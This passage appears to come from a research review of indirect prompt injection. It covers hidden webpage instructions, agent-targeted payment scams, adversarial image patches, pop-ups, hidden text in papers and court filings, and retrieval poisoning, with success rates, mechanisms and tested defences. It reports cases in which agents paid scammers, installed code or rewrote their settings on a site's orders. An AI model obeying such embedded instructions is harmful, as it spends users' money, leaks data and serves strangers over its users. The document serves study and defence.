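| Apparent aim | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model's work, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
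| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract data | 13 | 10 |

The team classes disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two overlap. The category sizes imply that at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts are in both. A site owner who feeds nonsense to a scraper (a program that copies pages in bulk) probably sees it as protecting the site. If so, the largest category looks more like a dispute over who may use online material than like crime.

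The protective instructions are split almost evenly between those protecting personal information and those protecting copyright. Some only state that AI companies may not train on the text, while others tell the model to stop work or spoil its output. Instructions for detecting bots usually give an AI system a small extra task that a person would never see or bother with. For example, an employer might put an instruction in a job advert telling AI systems to include a particular phrase in any application they write. A rarer version, with 598 instances, tells the agent to contact an address that the site owner monitors.

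These still count as injections under the definition used here, because an employer can set the rules for applying but has no authority over the applicant's agent. Many people would consider the employer's aim fair, though, and site owners have few better options. They usually use a file called robots.txt to request that crawlers stay out of parts of a site, but AI bots don't consistently respect it. Khodayari and colleagues argue that site owners need a machine-readable and enforceable way to state their wishes.

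An injection used to protect a page also affects legitimate readers. If it works, it gives nonsense both to a company collecting training data and to a blind reader whose assistant reads pages aloud.

Some instructions are meant to help. In its own search, Google found site authors who asked AI summaries to add relevant context, and treated this as benign. *Fooling AI Agents*, a report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a directive for AI agents to treat the attacks it describes as educational and not to follow them.

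### What models did with the pages

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether live injections work by picking 100 with different wording, one page for each, and having 13 models summarise every page in all four forms. People checked the results of all 5,200 trials by hand. The models followed the injected instruction in about 1.6% of the trials.

| Page representation | Compliance rate | Trials that ended in an error |
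|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The team thinks plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, so the model takes it for ordinary content. This explanation is plausible, but some injections were probably missing from some forms of the page. Stripping a page to text normally removes comments and attributes, and only the raw response includes headers. The 3.9% rate across all 100 could therefore understate the rate for the instructions that reached the model.

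Errors can be mistaken for resistance to the injection. HTML and raw responses are much longer than plain text, and some pages exceeded the amount of text a model can take in. The model then produced no usable summary, so it couldn't follow the injection. Excluding those trials raises the compliance rate only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, so errors don't explain most of the gap with plain text. This comparison is imperfect because the remaining trials tend to involve shorter pages or models that can take in more text. Failing on one page in four is also a problem for users who want a summary.

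Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, complied most often, at 4.2% overall and 8.0% on plain text. Large open models complied in 1.2% of trials, and medium-sized and closed models in 0.6%. The difference between medium and large rests on 12 and 14 successes, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the larger ones are worse. In plain text, every group followed at least 2.4% of the injections. (The closed models included GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken; benchmark results for current ones come later.)

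Closed models pointed out the injection in 25% of trials, and small models in fewer than 5%. In six cases a model recognised the instruction as malicious but still obeyed it. One switched to German, for example, and others returned the requested output with a warning about the page. This does little harm if the agent only writes summaries, since the user gets the warning, but it does more if the agent has already sent a payment. A defence that checks only whether the model gave a warning would count both cases as successes.

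The trials used one page per distinct wording, so a wording found once counted as much as one found thousands of times. The rates therefore describe the variety of injections on the web, not the chance that an agent will obey the next injection it encounters.

### Scams aimed at agents

A handful of instructions are meant to obtain money. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for such instructions in several of Common Crawl's monthly archives, which hold 2 to 3 billion pages each. Software matched known phrases, Google's Gemini model checked whether each passage fitted the page around it, and people reviewed the results. Most of the instructions were pranks, guidance, search promotion or attempts to keep agents away. The few designed to steal data or delete files mostly looked like experiments or pranks by individual site authors, and none made significant use of the more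 advanced methods in recent research.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts, so this could be a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The comparison also covers only three months.

Unit 42 described 12 cases in March 2026. Four tried to make an agent spend money, one each on a subscription, a donation, a pair of running shoes and a $5,000 transfer. A scam page for "military glasses" contained 24 injections meant to make AI ad checkers approve its advert. An attack like this can reach many people by misleading a single ad checker, so counting the agents that read the page would understate the danger. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on an ad checker in actual use.

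In April, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* listed ten live pages that the security company Forcepoint had found by matching four stock phrases. They include attempts to obtain secret keys, delete files and collect donations. Sewani thinks the shared templates point to organised tooling. Sewani may be right, but people also copy jokes and protest notices from each other, and Khodayari and colleagues saw the same repetition without finding coordination.

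The best evidence of planned fraud is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026. It describes a fake documentation site for a piece of Python software. A developer's agent may find the site when searching for help with the software. Hidden text and structured data on the site present a $3 licence key as the solution to an error. The page takes cards and cryptocurrency, and shows human visitors the same offer. Zscaler linked it to ten GitHub repositories that lead to similar sites. According to SC Media, the other sites asked for small payments to do things such as settle copyright disputes or download market analyses.

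This scam takes $3 per payment, so it is worthwhile only if many agents pay. Its creator also filled the page with search terms so that it would rank highly and reach more agents. Of all the pages in these reports, it comes closest to a broadcast injection for profit.

Zscaler gave an agent a browser and a payment tool, told it to work independently, and set no spending limit. The agent paid when running on 4 of the 26 models: two older Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test ran in a sandbox with no real money. Zscaler reports only whether the agent paid with each model, so it's unclear how often it would pay in repeated tests. Unlike many commercial agents, this one could also make a purchase without asking the user.

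A second campaign impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, using a site with hidden text instructing models to treat it as the official one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when the real one was available for comparison. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other web pages but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake. An agent that looked up the official address first would therefore have avoided this attack.

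### Why the counts differ

The reports searched different material and counted different things, so their totals can't be added together or ranked.

| Report | Material searched | What it counted | Tests of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | 1.2 billion archived pages, plus phrase searches of two scanning services | 15,387 instances on 2,042 hosts | Summaries by 13 models |
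| Google | Several monthly archives of 2–3 billion pages | Types of injection and a 32% rise, without totals | None |
| Unit 42 | Its own security data | 12 cases and percentages by type | None |
| Sewani | Forcepoint's security data | 10 pages | None |
| Zscaler | Malicious sites it had observed | 2 campaigns, with 11 sites listed | Sandbox tests of 26 models |
| Andrews | Headers of 217 million archived responses | 30 sites with injection attempts | Tests of three Claude models |

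Khodayari and colleagues found injections in the headers of 1,640 hosts. Andrews searched a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 archive and found header injections on 30 sites, mostly pranks. But most of the 1,640 hosts must have come from Censys and Shodan, because only 285 hosts in Khodayari and colleagues' Common Crawl sample had an injection anywhere. That sample was also about five times as large as Andrews's. Allowing for both differences, the two results are not far apart.

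Khodayari and colleagues reviewed matches in the body of a page in context but accepted every match in a header as genuine, reasoning that such phrases have no normal use there. trackr.live finds this reasoning plausible but notes that a test server or a copied configuration could also produce a header match.

The two studies also differ widely on visibility. Unit 42 classed 37.8% of its injections as visible plain text, compared with under 2% in the Khodayari study. Definitions may explain part of the gap, since Unit 42 counts text in a page footer as visible, and the Khodayari test may have counted some footers as hidden. Unit 42's list of delivery methods also omits headers, which held half of the Khodayari instances. Unit 42's data come from a security company's monitoring, which may pick up different kinds of sites than a general archive does. That could also help explain why 14.2% of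 its cases aimed to destroy data, while instructions to run commands of any kind made up about 1% of the Khodayari instances.

Researchers classify these instructions differently. One of Sewani's ten pages claims that the copyright owner has forbidden AI systems to answer questions about it. Sewani calls this a denial-of-service attack, an attempt to stop a system from working. Khodayari and colleagues would probably have classified it as data protection. Unit 42 grades severity by what the page's author seems to want, so a joke about deleting a database can rank as critical even if no agent would act on it.

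Some pages appear in more than one report. Unit 42 and Forcepoint both list the page with the $5,000 transfer, and Unit 42 and Zscaler both list the site selling running shoes. Several of these reports may partly describe the same small group of sites.

Most text that websites address to AI is ordinary guidance. Andrews found 7,959 sites that sent a header meant for AI systems, and 7,271 of them used it to point to another resource. Often this was llms.txt, a file that describes a site to language models. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined 584,107 of these files and found prompt injections in only a few. A filter that blocked everything written for AI would remove a lot of useful guidance along with a few attacks.

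### Attempts and harm

These six reports establish that people have published webpages with instructions for AI agents and, in two cases, that some models follow those instructions in tests. None of the reports documents an agent in ordinary use obeying one of the pages and causing someone to lose money or data.

Some later accounts claim more than Zscaler's report shows. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states in an AI-generated summary that the two campaigns Zscaler reported resulted in financial losses. The cryptocurrency wallet in the first campaign had received money, but in larger amounts than the scam asked for, and Zscaler suggests that the payments may have come from earlier attacks. Zscaler does write of "measurable real-world impact", but it measured that impact in sandbox tests.

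The lack of confirmed victims is weak evidence that there are none. Someone who scans webpages can see the instruction but not the agents that read it. To find harm, they would need the agents' logs, payment records or complaints from users. A person who loses $3 on a licence key may never notice.

There is better evidence that agents in real use act on instructions from websites. Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026) relays an August report by Ars Technica that documentation files on more than 100 websites referred to potentially dangerous code, which many AI agents installed automatically. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* attributes a similar attack through llms.txt to researchers. The llms.txt attack was therefore a demonstration and not a crime, but it went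 beyond a sandbox test because it involved companies' own agents.

Documentation suits attackers because agents often have good reason to follow it. Andrews saw the same effect on a small scale with three Claude models running in Claude Code, a programming agent. By default, the models noticed the instructions in her test headers but ignored them. When the user's prompt asked them to do as the site directed, they complied in seven of nine runs. That prompt gave the site some authority, and the models had to judge how much.

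## Images that carry instructions

An image can carry instructions to an AI agent in two ways. It may contain words that the model reads. Or an attacker may have slightly changed many of its pixels, so that a person sees an ordinary photograph but the model produces an output the attacker chose. These pixel changes are the visual equivalent of AudioHijack's altered recordings, and computing them normally requires a model's weights.

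Some attacks fall in between, using text that a model can read but a person would probably miss. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) mentions two earlier examples: faint text in screenshots given to the AI browser Comet, and text that becomes visible only when software shrinks the image.

Words in an image can reach more models than pixel changes can, because any model that reads well may respond to them, whereas pixel changes exploit the internals of particular models. Neither affects an agent that receives a page only as plain text or HTML, because its model never receives the picture. The evidence on both comes from researchers' own tests, whereas people have already put text instructions on live webpages.

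### The first demonstrations

In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) altered images and sound clips to steer two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. In their examples, an innocent user just asked the model to describe the file. In some cases the model replied with the attacker's text, such as a phishing message. In others it followed the attacker's instruction for the rest of the conversation, while still answering questions about the picture.

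These were proofs of concept, and the researchers reported no success rates. They set no limit on how much an image could change, and some of the changes looked like image-processing glitches. Writing the instruction in the picture as text did not work on either model.

*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) studied a user who wants a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The user is the attacker, so this is a jailbreak and not an indirect injection, but it is relevant here because one image worked with many different requests. The researchers prepared images using 66 derogatory sentences and paired them with 40 harmful requests to MiniGPT-4. The model complied with requests about violence and crime 50% of the time with an ordinary image and 87% of the time with the most effective altered image, although the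 sentences used to prepare it were not about crime.

The effect carried over to other models, but unevenly. On a standard set of prompts, an image prepared for MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic replies from InstructBLIP from 34% to 58%, close to the 61% for an image prepared for InstructBLIP itself. On LLaVA, the same approach raised the share only from 9% to 18%, compared with 52% for an image prepared for LLaVA. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both contain the language model Vicuna, while this version of LLaVA used a different one. As with the two Mistral voice models, sharing a component seems to help an attack carry over.

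### Patches on a computer screen

Some agents operate a computer by taking a screenshot, deciding where to click or type, and then taking another. Any picture on the screen therefore enters the model's input, even if it has nothing to do with the task.

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) made "malicious image patches" to attack AI agents and tested them in a simulated Windows environment on agents that used Meta's open Llama 3.2 vision models. A patch covered about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop background or as the picture in a post on the social network Bluesky. It was designed to make the agent fill up the computer's memory or open a pornographic website. The post is more relevant to broadcast attacks because anyone can publish one.

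A patch prepared for one request and one screenshot worked every time on that pair but never on a different screenshot. Preparing patches on 12 requests and 12 screenshots together made them much more general.

| What was new to the patch | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Requests and screen layouts | 75–100% |
| Requests, layouts and the software that labels items on the screen | 24–98% |
| A request and layouts, with the agent reaching the post after several steps | 38–67% |
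| The model | Did not carry over effectively |

The ranges cover the two harmful actions and two settings for how randomly the model picks its words. The first two rows also cover both places where the team put the patch.

The last row shows the biggest limit on a posted image. One patch, prepared for three versions of Llama 3.2 at once, hijacked each of them in more than 90% of trials. It failed on a fourth version from the same family, even though the first three included a close relative of the same size. A posted patch could therefore hijack many agents that run the same open model, whatever their users had asked for, but have little effect on agents that run other models. The tests also placed the altered post first in the feed, where an agent was sure to see it.

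Aichberger and colleagues point out that if these agents become as common as chatbots, a success rate of one in a million could still compromise hundreds of computers. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that hundreds of millions of agents see the patch, and very few posts get an audience like that. (A hijacked agent might also repost the image, a danger that belongs with agents that pass an injection on.)

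### What limits an altered image

A picture rarely reaches a model exactly as its author posted it, because websites compress uploads and agents resize screenshots to fit the model. Aichberger and colleagues accounted for the agent's resizing when they made their patches, so their results already reflect it. They suggest that random cropping, recompression or blurring could weaken a patch, but they did not test this, and they warn that these changes might also make the agent worse at reading the screen.

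In *Attention Hijacking* (2026), altered images tested on the same model used to prepare them still worked in about 75% of trials, on average, after added noise, JPEG compression, rotation or cropping. Ordinary compression and cropping probably won't disable an altered image reliably. Qi and colleagues tried a stronger treatment, adding noise to the image and having an image generator restore it. For one altered image, this cut the rate of toxic replies from 67% to between 30% and 39%, about the same as the 35% for an ordinary picture. For a more lightly altered image, the rate fell only from 54% to between 38% and 50%.

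Getting an image to work on a different model is much harder. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) covers more than 40 models and reports great difficulty in finding images that worked broadly across them. The partial successes were between models that had started out identical. Hiding an attack may also make it less general. *MIRAGE* (2026) gives this as a reason its own patches, which are hard to see and cover only small parts of a page, work poorly on other models.

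Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Repeat-After-Me* why an image that makes one language model call a tool may not work on another. Pixel changes that fool one image classifier often fool others, but a classifier only picks from a fixed list of labels. To call a tool, a language model has to write a long output with every name and value correct, so a small difference between two models can make the call fail.

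### Words that models can read

Chen, Tsai and colleagues also compared attacks that change pixels with attacks that use words on three recent commercial models. Each test used a scanned document and an ordinary question about it. The attacker tried to make the model call a particular tool with exact inputs, although the user had not requested that call. For the attack with words, an automated search revised the text for up to 50 rounds based on the model's responses.

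| Model | Pixel changes prepared on other models | Words prepared on this model | Words prepared on Claude Opus 4.7 | Words prepared with another document and question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 47% | 20% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0–10% | 85% | 39% | 56% |

In 2023, LLaVA and PandaGPT did not follow words written in a picture, but current models read pictures well enough to be attacked through them. The wording still matters a great deal, since an earlier method that also wrote instructions into the image succeeded in at most 18% of these tests.

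The last two columns are the most useful for judging a broadcast attack. Success fell by more than half when the model changed and by about a third when the document and question changed. The study tested these changes separately, but a published picture would usually encounter both at once, so its success rate would probably be lower than in either column.

In a second set of tests, the attacker tried to make the models reveal personal details that their standing instructions told them to protect. This worked 90% to 99% of the time. An attacker benefits only if the reply goes somewhere the attacker can see it, such as a public channel.

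The team tested that kind of setting with OpenClaw, an agent that users can connect to the chat service Discord. In a simulation, the attacker posted in the channel and tried to make the agent rewrite a settings file that it loads every time it starts. Text alone succeeded in 0% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 32% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and adding an image raised those rates to 90% and 100%. The researchers then sent one image and one message to a real OpenClaw agent, which downloaded and ran a harmful script. These tests involved one agent at a time, though many agents could read the same Discord channel.

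Words in an image can also get past filters that would catch the same words as plain text. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) notes that commonly used filters check text but not the pixels of an accompanying image.

### Pop-ups

A pop-up needs no hidden changes, because it works by looking like something the agent should click. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) added pop-ups to two sets of computer tasks and tested five of that year's leading models. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared. The clicks had no consequences, so this figure measures how easily the agents were distracted, not how often they did harm.

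Those pop-ups also contained a summary of the user's request, which a stranger would not normally know. When the attacker had to guess the request from what was on the screen, the success rate fell by a relative 61%. A general alarm unrelated to the task drew clicks in 90% of steps in one set-up and 1% in another. The 86% figure therefore does not reliably predict how well a pop-up sent to everyone would work.

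*VPI-Bench* (2025) followed with 306 test cases on five platforms. The highest attack success rates were 51% against agents that control a whole computer and 100% against agents that work in a browser.

The November 2026 tests by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues suggest that an attacker may not need to know the request after all. They wrote six notices that looked like routine website messages, such as a reminder to sign in, and used the same six on copies of ten real sites. They also set a stricter standard for success, which required the agent to download a file, type into a fake login page or grant a permission. With no defence, an agent running on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, did one of these things in 89% of runs when it received a list of the page's clickable items along with the screenshot, and in 92% with the screenshot alone. These rates may be high partly because each notice had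 only one button and sat on top of a still picture of the site, which left the agent little else to click.

The pop-ups carried over between models far better than pixel changes do. The team took pages that had worked on Qwen3-VL-8B and tested them on two other open models, Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B, where average success was between 84% and 95%. None of the three is a leading commercial model, so it's unclear how well the pages would work on the agents most people use. An advertiser could show such a pop-up on many sites at once, but a browser that withholds unrelated advertising frames from its agent, as Chrome's published design does, would block that route.

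### Phone notifications

Attackers have fewer places to hide instructions on phones. *MobileProbe* (2026) notes that Android keeps apps separate, which largely prevents outsiders from adding hidden page code. Notifications are an exception, since they appear on top of whatever app the agent is using.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks*, sent text-message notifications meant to make agents on a simulated phone stop before finishing their tasks. In the strongest version, a notification also arrived while the model was choosing its next action, so the screen had changed by the time it acted. The team used 61 easy tasks from AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks for testing agents.

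Across all the models and agents in this test, the strongest attack succeeded in 21% to 93% of tasks. The 93% came from a weak model, GLM-4V-Plus, in one type of agent. That agent completed only 13% of its tasks without an attack and 11% under attack, so there was little for the attack to disrupt. The GPT-4o result is more informative because, in the same type of agent, that model completed 61% of its tasks without an attack. The attack succeeded in 72% of tasks and reduced completion to 20%.

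A text message normally goes to a chosen phone number, so it isn't a broadcast in itself. A notification from a popular app would be closer to one, but the researchers did not test those.

### Signs in the physical world

Every passing machine with a camera can read the same roadside sign. *CHAI* (2025) describes signs intended to mislead models that control machines. In tests on a drone making an emergency landing, a driving system and a tracking system, the attacks succeeded up to 93% of the time. (The match with the AndroidWorld figure is a coincidence.) Printed signs also influenced the decisions of a real robotic vehicle. The signs worked in different languages and weather, and from different viewpoints. These results show that one sign can work in many conditions, but not how many makes of vehicle it would affect.

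Machines can't just ignore all writing, because some signs keep people safe. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes two cases with a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. In one, a user asked the arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, and it did so despite a handwritten warning that the paint was still wet. In the other, it refused a reasonable request because of words in a nearby artwork. The researchers' own filter handled both correctly, but two cases are too few to show how reliable it is.

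The same problem arises when road workers direct traffic with handheld signs, and *CHAI* mentions online videos of self-driving vehicles struggling to follow these signs. A vehicle has to obey a worker's sign and ignore a prankster's, even if the wording is identical.

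## Documents, software packages and shared knowledge bases

A PDF can contain text that doesn't appear on the printed page. The file holds instructions for drawing characters, images and shapes, and software can extract the characters without drawing anything, which is how people can search a PDF, copy from it or have it read aloud. But this also picks up characters that are the same colour as the paper, too small to notice, or covered by something else. A black bar over a name, for example, may hide the name from readers but leave it in the file. In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, a warning to other courts, the Louisiana judge Schlegel asks whether a court's software might take in one document while the judge reads another.

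Whether invisible text reaches a model depends on the software that opens the file. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested white text and tiny text on several common tools. ChatGPT and two tools that read the PDF's own text passed both kinds to the model. Google's Gemini service did not, and neither did a tool that received each page as a picture, which contains only what a person would see.

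*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small experiment with two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page. Both had five problems and an optional challenge, but the second also had invisible text that included a sixth problem. Howard asked two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, for a complete answer sheet to each version. Both assistants solved only the visible problems in the ordinary quiz, but in the altered quiz they also solved the sixth problem correctly.

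Both assistants noticed something odd. Claude noted in its answer sheet that the sixth problem was in the file but not on the page, and included it "for completeness". Codex wrote in its answer sheet that it treated notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions, but it still gave the solution. The invisible text also contained requests for the model's identity and a cryptographic signature, which neither assistant provided. They probably answered the sixth problem because it looked like part of the task. The extra equation was harmless, but accepting an extra item hidden in a purchase order could cost money. Howard ran each assistant only once on each version, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

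### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Scientific journals and conferences send each submission to a few researchers, who recommend whether to accept it. Many forbid these reviewers to use AI, but some reviewers use it anyway. An author who expects this has a reason to include text addressed to the AI in the submission.

In July 2025, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 preprints (papers posted publicly before formal publication) with hidden instructions for AI reviewers. Ten demanded a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three outlined a whole review, including strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention. Much of the wording was identical across papers, which suggests that authors copied it from each other. All 18 were on one server used heavily by computer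 scientists, and Lin found none on four others. The true number is probably higher, because authors could have hidden text in a submission and removed it before posting the paper.

Some people defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a trap would work just as well with a neutral instruction, but all of these instructions favoured the author. The organisers of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) took a similar view in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). They compared the practice to offering a reviewer a bribe, which makes the author guilty even though the reviewer isn't allowed to take it.

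Keuper measured how much such instructions could change a review. He took 1,000 papers submitted to a 2024 machine-learning conference and had ten models review them under three conditions: with no injection, with a short injection favouring the paper, and with a short injection against it. The table shows results for six of the models, where a paper counts as accepted if the model rated it "borderline accept" or higher. By the same measure, human reviewers accepted 43%.

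| Model | Accepted, no injection | Accepted, favourable injection | Accepted, unfavourable injection | Ratings not on the conference's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% | 56% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% | 70% |

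The unfavourable injection shows how completely a short text could control the first four models. The favourable one often changed little, because several models accepted nearly everything anyway. It would have helped an author most with GPT-5-mini. Llama and DeepSeek hardly reacted, but this doesn't make them safer. More than half of their ratings were numbers that the review form didn't allow, so they were probably bad at following any instructions.

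These figures don't account for hidden text being lost during extraction, because Keuper put the injection directly into the model's input, ahead of the paper. They also depend on a careless reviewer who asks for a review and copies out the result. In Lin's informal testing, hidden text made no difference when the user explicitly asked for critical comments.

### Conferences that hide text themselves

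The best evidence that hidden text works outside the laboratory comes from conference organisers, who used it to catch reviewers breaking rules on AI use. Some reviewers for ICML 2026 had agreed not to use AI. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe how, as the conference's organisers, they added an invisible instruction to every submitted PDF, telling any AI system to include two particular phrases in its review. They picked each paper's two phrases at random from a list of 170,000.

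An honest reviewer would almost never use both phrases by chance. Even if a review contained 50 phrases from the list, the chance that they included the two hidden in its paper would be about (50 ÷ 170,000)², or one in 12 million. People also checked every match by hand, in case a reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text.

The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They removed those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reviewer responsible for each paper had broken the rule.

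So in hundreds of cases, a model in ordinary use followed a hidden instruction in a document, and the person using it passed on the result. The studies of live webpages have no comparable evidence. The compliance rate can't be calculated from the 1%, however, because nobody knows how many reviewers gave their papers to an AI system. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The instruction was also easy to follow, since the reviewers' systems only had to add a harmless phrase to the text of a review. A model that will do that might still refuse to send an email or make a payment.

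Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method catches only reviewers who use AI carelessly. The hidden instruction still counts as an injection, as an employer's instruction in a job advert does, because the organisers have no authority over a reviewer's AI system. *Publish to Perish* (2025) argues that injections in peer review can serve benign purposes such as detection, and ICML 2025 also accepted hidden text for that purpose in its statement.

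Hidden text can also harm people who did nothing wrong. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, used the same approach in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer found the hidden text after converting a paper to another format. He assumed the authors had put it there and rejected the paper, but changed his mind when he found similar text in a second one. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without finding out. The organisers told reviewers who wrote to them not to penalise the papers. Auer objects that such traps treat reviewers as suspects, while Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML, reports overwhelming support from researchers tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot.

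### Court filings

On 24 July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed a motion in a Connecticut court and used invisible text in it to instruct AI systems to agree with the motion and help reverse a clerk's ruling. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that the court noticed odd white space in the document and looked more closely. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that the plaintiff then hid more text in later filings, mostly jokes and a link to a video.

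The plaintiff called the first hidden text an audit to find out whether the court was using AI. The judge didn't find this credible. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes at length from the decision of 6 August. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect on any ruling, but the judge held that the attempt was wrong in itself. He compared it to a private message to the court that the other side cannot see or answer. The plaintiff may continue the case but must now file on paper. This penalty suits the offence because printing removes text that only software can read.

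404 Media also gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff and, when asked about an injection, replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. This was a single trial, and a model's account of what influenced it is weak evidence.

Some courts use AI to process filings. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) describes a labour court in Bahia, Brazil, whose AI tool, Galileu, detected a hidden instruction in a lawyer's document. This summary is AI-generated, like the OECD entry that overstated the harm from Zscaler's two campaigns. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that a Brazilian court fined two lawyers for invisible text telling its AI systems not to challenge their petition. This may be the same case.

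### How retrieval spreads one document

A court filing or a submitted paper has only a few intended readers. A document in a shared knowledge base, such as a company's help pages or a copy of Wikipedia, can reach anyone who asks a question it seems to answer. This happens through retrieval, in which a system searches a collection and adds the passages it finds to the model's input.

In a typical system, software first splits the documents into passages of perhaps 100 words. A small model called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, an encoder turns that into a vector too. The system then scores every passage by how close its vector is to the question's:

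score = similarity(question vector, passage vector)

The retriever gives the language model the question and the *k* highest-scoring passages, often five or ten. The model uses these passages to write its answer.

A planted passage therefore reaches the model whenever fewer than *k* other passages score higher. In this basic design, the score depends on the question and the collection, not on the user's identity, so everyone who asks the same question gets the same passages, and similar questions often retrieve many of the same ones. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, point out that one poisoned document can for this reason affect every user whose question retrieves it. The attacker may not need to break into anything, since some knowledge bases take in product reviews, support tickets or public webpages.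 *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that planted material can keep working across many questions and sessions.

The same mechanism also limits the attack. A planted passage about one company's refund policy will not affect users who ask about delivery times. Its reach is roughly the number of people who ask questions similar enough to retrieve it, so a popular question is a much better target than an obscure one.

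### False facts in a large collection

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, tested how few planted passages an attacker needs. They chose 100 questions for each of three collections, which held 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages. For every question, they picked a wrong answer and added five passages supporting it. The attacker could not see the collection or use the retrieval system or the language model. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively. A larger collection gave no real protection, as the attack still succeeded between 94% and 100% of the time in a test on 21 million Wikipedia passages.

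These passages contained false statements, which makes the attack closer to misinformation than to a command. Zou and colleagues also planted instructions that told the model what to answer, and these succeeded for 62%, 93% and 71% of the questions in the three collections. The instructions were less effective than the false statements, partly because the system retrieved them less often in two of the collections.

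The set-up favoured the attacker, because the system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five. In most cases all the retrieved passages were false, so the model had no conflicting evidence. The success rate fell when the system retrieved more than five passages. It was also lower, at 52% to 72%, for a simple agent that could search repeatedly before answering.

The defences that Zou and colleagues tried included these:

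- Rewording the user's question before the search, so that passages written for the original wording might not come up. Success fell only from 97% to 87%, from 99% to 93%, and from 91% to 79%.
- Flagging text that a language model finds hard to predict, which can be a sign of machine-made gibberish. The planted passages were fluent, so any setting that caught most of them also flagged a large share of honest ones.
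- Removing exact duplicates. This made no difference.

Later work made the test harder for the attacker. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) showed that one planted passage per question could be enough. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, then tested a single planted passage against four systems, all running on GPT-5-mini, again with a collection of about 2.7 million passages. Korn used 921 questions for which an ordinary search returned good evidence in its top ten results, so the false passage had to compete with a true one.

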